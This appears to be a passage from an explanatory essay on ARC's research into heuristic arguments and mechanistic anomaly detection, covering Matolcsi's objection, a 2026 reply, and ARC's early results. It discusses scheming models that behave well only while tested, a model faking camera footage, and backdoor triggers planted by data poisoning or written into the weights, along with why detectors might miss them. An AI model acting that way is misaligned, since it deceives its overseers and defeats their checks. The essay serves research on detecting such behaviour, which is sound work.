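ARC doesn't expect to prove such things. It wants reasoning closer to what convinces mathematicians that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), which nobody has proved. Around a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, both would be prime about once in (ln n)² cases, or once in 430 near a billion (own calculation). This rate falls so slowly that the expected number of pairs is infinite. Anyone who notices a connection between n and n + 2 can improve the estimate.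 For example, they are either both odd or both even, which roughly doubles the rate.

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument and hopes to create a formal language for it. Other programs would use the arguments, so no person would need to understand them.

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC hopes that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an argument for why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together could have up to 175 billion of its own. A search could then find the argument in parallel with training, updating it after each step with a change no larger than the step's change to the model. Cryptographic obfuscation could make the finished weights unreadable, but an observer working alongside training could still record each piece of structure as training adds it.

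ARC gives a counterexample to the simple version of this hope. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, which takes perhaps 200 bits to state. Some correlations between distant cells exist only because of particular moving patterns, and describing such a pattern can take more bits than the rule. But a pattern can produce a strong correlation only if it often forms by chance, so a search that takes no more computation than the simulation should find it. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. ARC has neither proved this conjecture nor found a clear counterexample to it.

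### Flagging an unusual reason

Suppose ARC had an explanation, π, of why the diamond normally appears on camera. When the model predicts a diamond for a new input, ARC would ask whether π covers that case. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same, but not because the atoms stayed in place. Even an atom-for-atom copy should raise an alarm. The diamond normally persists because its atoms withstand small disturbances, and the robbery was a large one.

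More generally, let f be a number computed from the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears, and let E[f] be its average over a set of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted inputs. If much of it comes from some other mechanism, x* is a mechanistic anomaly.

ARC hopes this could expose a scheming model. During training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After release, its answers start to vary with what serves its goal. A backdoor is a simpler test case, in which the defender has the suspicious input, as in the defendability theorem.

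This works only if different mechanisms can be told apart, and ARC is not sure they can be. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses Fermat's test for prime numbers to illustrate the difficulty. To test n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Every prime passes, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its factors, all divide 560 (own calculation). Primes pass for a different reason, but the test result is the same.

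Better tests for primes were unknown until the 1970s, and Fermat's test doesn't show how to find them. ARC's post gives perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with the cameras.

### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. ARC announced his 2025 series of posts about the obstacles on its own blog. His greatest worry is about empirical regularities, patterns that a model has taken from its data and that have no further explanation inside the model. The objection goes as follows:

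1. An explanation has to accept some regularities. "Obama" follows "Barack" because a man of that name won the 2008 election, which had economic and political causes of its own. None of that history is inside GPT-2, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to treat the pair as a brute fact.
2. It must not accept others. Suppose a model behaves nicely in tests whenever the prompt asks it to. If the explanation puts this down to the training data and stops there, it would miss a model that wants power and has worked out that good behavior in tests helps it get there.
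3. Nobody has a rule that separates the two kinds. "Obama" seems simple, but it is unclear how to define "simple" so that the definition includes this pair and excludes anything that could conceal deception.
4. Without a rule, the search for explanations may go wrong. It has a limited budget, set as a percentage of the computation used for training, and could spend it all on facts that the model itself can't explain.

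At the time, ARC wanted a loss function that would measure how important each regularity was to explain, rather than a line between regularities to explain and regularities to take as given. The search would then start with whatever was easiest and most important. Matolcsi calls setting these priorities the capacity allocation problem, and he saw no workable plan for solving it.

His main example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts but has learned no theory that connects them. An explanation that lists the two facts separately describes this model correctly, but one that derives both from gravity would be better by most standards.

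The derivation takes work. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as an apple is, so its acceleration due to gravity should be about 3,600 times smaller, or 0.0027 meters per second squared. The Moon's distance and its orbital period of 27.3 days give the same figure (own calculation). A loss function that rewards such connections would lead the search to repeat Newton's work, although nothing in the network corresponds to it. The search could then take far more compute than training the model did, and it might never reach the behavior that matters for safety.

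Leaving out facts about the world doesn't solve the problem. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could cleanly separate a model's picture of the world from the rest of its processing. Some of that picture also matters for safety. For example, estimating how likely a model is to receive a signal to start a coup requires explaining its picture of what it will encounter after release. A model's own workings may also include many facts that the model can't explain, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology.

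ARC usually answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never found out how to make this precise. At the time, ARC was studying small networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands.

The answer also fits poorly with ARC's aim of explaining what really happens. If a model solves problems by running Python code, its success depends on the Python interpreter working properly, whatever the model believes about it. Similarly, we expect to find food in a store because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves, and any short explanation of events in a world full of agents will include steps like this. But the step "a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond" is consistent with both an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes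 the video.

ARC also considered working backwards from harm. A slow but trustworthy checker would judge whether an action was catastrophic, and the search would only have to find an explanation for why the model's actions rarely failed the check. Matolcsi writes that nobody had a plan for tracing a verdict back through the checker to the relevant parts of the model. Artificial inputs with an exact mathematical definition don't avoid the problem either, because realistic ones would have to come from a generator trained on real data, which would then contain the empirical regularities.

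### First replies

One defender of ARC's approach replied in the comments that training already solves capacity allocation. A model doesn't have enough parameters to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, so it learns something more general, but it stores "Obama" as it is. Nobody has to specify which facts get which treatment, so ARC only needs a loss function for explanations that parallels training. The explanation will then treat as basic only what training treats as basic. Deception wouldn't qualify, because a model that deceives on purpose produces that behavior by computation.

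Matolcsi was not convinced. He isn't very surprised that a preference for simplicity, combined with data, produces a good model of the world, but this preference doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. The search for explanations must also reliably explain scheming, even though doing so neither improves the model's performance nor makes anything simpler, and it must not waste effort on other things that are equally irrelevant to performance.

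This is a fair objection to the claim that copying training is enough. A schemer's goal may take no more bits than the intended one, so a search that favors whatever training favors might not single out the schemer's goal.

A researcher at ARC had argued that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would be valuable whatever happened with anomaly detection. In the comments, after more thought and discussion, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, because any model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. The researcher saw one possible exception, estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, but didn't find it compelling. The researcher still thought empirical regularities were no harder than the rest of the problem and would be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

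### The 2026 reply

A much bolder reply followed in 2026. Its author, very probably Paul Christiano, mentions being back at ARC. Christiano's MATS profile page, *Paul Christiano*, lists him as ARC's executive director, and *Returning to ARC* (2026) announces his return in that role.

The reply separates facts about computation from facts about data. In 2025, ARC thought it might have to accept some logical facts as inexplicable, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. But one could then accept "the model tells the truth" on the same grounds. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to derive that number from the mechanism more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

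No analysis of a model's weights can establish facts about data, such as how often people ask for help with homework. In a personal overview of the agenda, a researcher at ARC argues that it should be safe to learn such facts from samples, because nature hasn't been optimized the way the model's weights have. Gradient descent has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them.

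ARC would learn facts about the data much as a model does, by training something to predict them. It still has to choose which facts to learn, and the reply suggests learning roughly the ones that the model learns. In Matolcsi's example, the explanation could then take the falling apples and the orbiting Moon as given, since both are facts about the world. It would need gravity only if gravity helped to predict the model's performance. (The reply doesn't return to this example, but the answer follows from its position.)

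The reply also argues that explaining the computation no longer requires capacity allocation. ARC now imagines a family of estimators,

G_m(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the computing budget and π is the explanation. If the network is random, π can be empty. If it is a trained network with a trillion parameters, a single π of about the same size should be enough to answer typical questions about it. Unimportant details stay out of π, and the estimator deals with them by spending more computation.

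The reply to Matolcsi's second and third premises is to prefer simpler facts, without drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. "The model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is short in English, but as a fact about the data it is about as complex as the model itself. It could be a fact about the data if someone had drawn inputs at random and discarded every one on which this particular model misbehaved. No reasonable learner would adopt that hypothesis, because stating it requires describing the whole model, which could take many billions of bits, compared with perhaps a few dozen for "Obama" after "Barack" (own calculation).

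ARC hopes to find a huge collection of such small facts from which it can derive the model's performance. Sometimes no simpler explanation exists, as when the data are the inputs and outputs of a random function. But a misaligned model needs machinery for planning, memory and inference, and its behavior follows from that machinery, so a simpler explanation of that behavior should exist.

Matolcsi thanked the author for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the subject to engage with it.

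### Small harmful regularities

The 2026 reply compares a small harmless fact with a very large claim about good behavior, but a harmful fact can also be small. If an attacker plants the 96-bit rule in the training corpus, "this response follows this phrase" is true of the data and about as simple as the fact about Obama, so a preference for simple facts would not exclude it. If the trusted inputs include some of the poisoned examples, an anomaly detector could treat the planted response as normal.

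The argument about nature doesn't help with poisoned data either, because the attacker optimized that data. A footnote in ARC's overview mentions data poisoning as an exception.

An explanation can accept a fact as given and still count its consequences, though. ARC also wants to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and the planted reply would count towards that estimate if the definition of catastrophe covered it. But the trigger would almost never appear in ordinary inputs, so its contribution could easily be smaller than the estimate's error. The ARC researcher who made the partial concession named this problem of small estimates as one of the most worrying objections. To avoid it, the estimate would have to allow for an attacker who types the phrase on purpose.

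A trigger that someone writes directly into the weights is not a fact about the data, so ARC would have to explain it as part of the computation. An explanation of why the model gets a low loss could leave the trigger out, since it doesn't affect the loss. The more ambitious 2026 version is meant to cover all the structure the model has learned. Even then, according to the reply, a very specific question of n bits may need another n bits of explanation. A three-word phrase needs very little extra explanation, but an auditor who doesn't know the phrase doesn't know which question to ask.

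The reply is more convincing about hidden goals. "The model pursues this goal" is a claim about the model's computation, so an explanation isn't allowed to take it as given, no matter how few bits the goal takes.

This depends on keeping the two kinds of fact apart, which the reply admits will take real work. For example, a corpus may contain many conversations in which an assistant behaves well. That is a simple fact about the data, and an explanation may use it, but it would still have to show how the model gets from those conversations to its own good behavior. An explanation that skipped this step would make exactly the mistake that Matolcsi warned about. (The example is not from the exchange.)

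### ARC's results so far

ARC's clearest successes are with random networks. ARC has an algorithm that takes the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of stacked layers, and estimates its average output on normally distributed inputs. The algorithm calculates statistical properties of each layer's activity from those of the layer before. Averaged over random weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than running the network on samples. ARC has also developed methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, and it has started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

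These methods never assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. ARC's overview illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 540 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.08. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that both scores are equally likely and that different numbers are unrelated. It therefore still expects the scores of all the other numbers to average zero, and its estimate is only about 0.00000007 (own calculation). If the starting assumptions are wrong, the estimate may be very poor, but ARC believes that there will then be an argument that can correct it.

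Trained networks need such corrections because training gives them structure that random networks lack. ARC acknowledges in its overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type and has no clear definition of "mechanistic". *Returning to ARC* gives the example of GPT-5.6's success rate on randomly generated math problems, which anyone can measure but nobody can predict by analyzing how the model works.

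ARC has spent very little time on real data. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown center. One can estimate the center from samples and then use it to calculate a function's average output. Suppose the spread and the true center are both 1 and the function squares its input. With 100 samples, averaging the outputs directly gives a mean squared error of 0.06, while estimating the center first gives about 0.04 (own calculation). The overview describes the harder cases as well-defined technical questions that ARC hasn't got around to.

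Anomaly detection is less developed. According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why models get a low loss.

Estimates of ARC's chances differ widely. Matolcsi puts the chance that its full plan succeeds at about zero and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals at about 10%. By its estimate, all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but the chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena is less than even.

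Those goals include separating what a model has learned about its environment from its computational machinery, the distinction the 2026 reply relies on. According to the reply, ARC could probably test this separation fairly quickly, but only once it can explain networks in purely computational environments.
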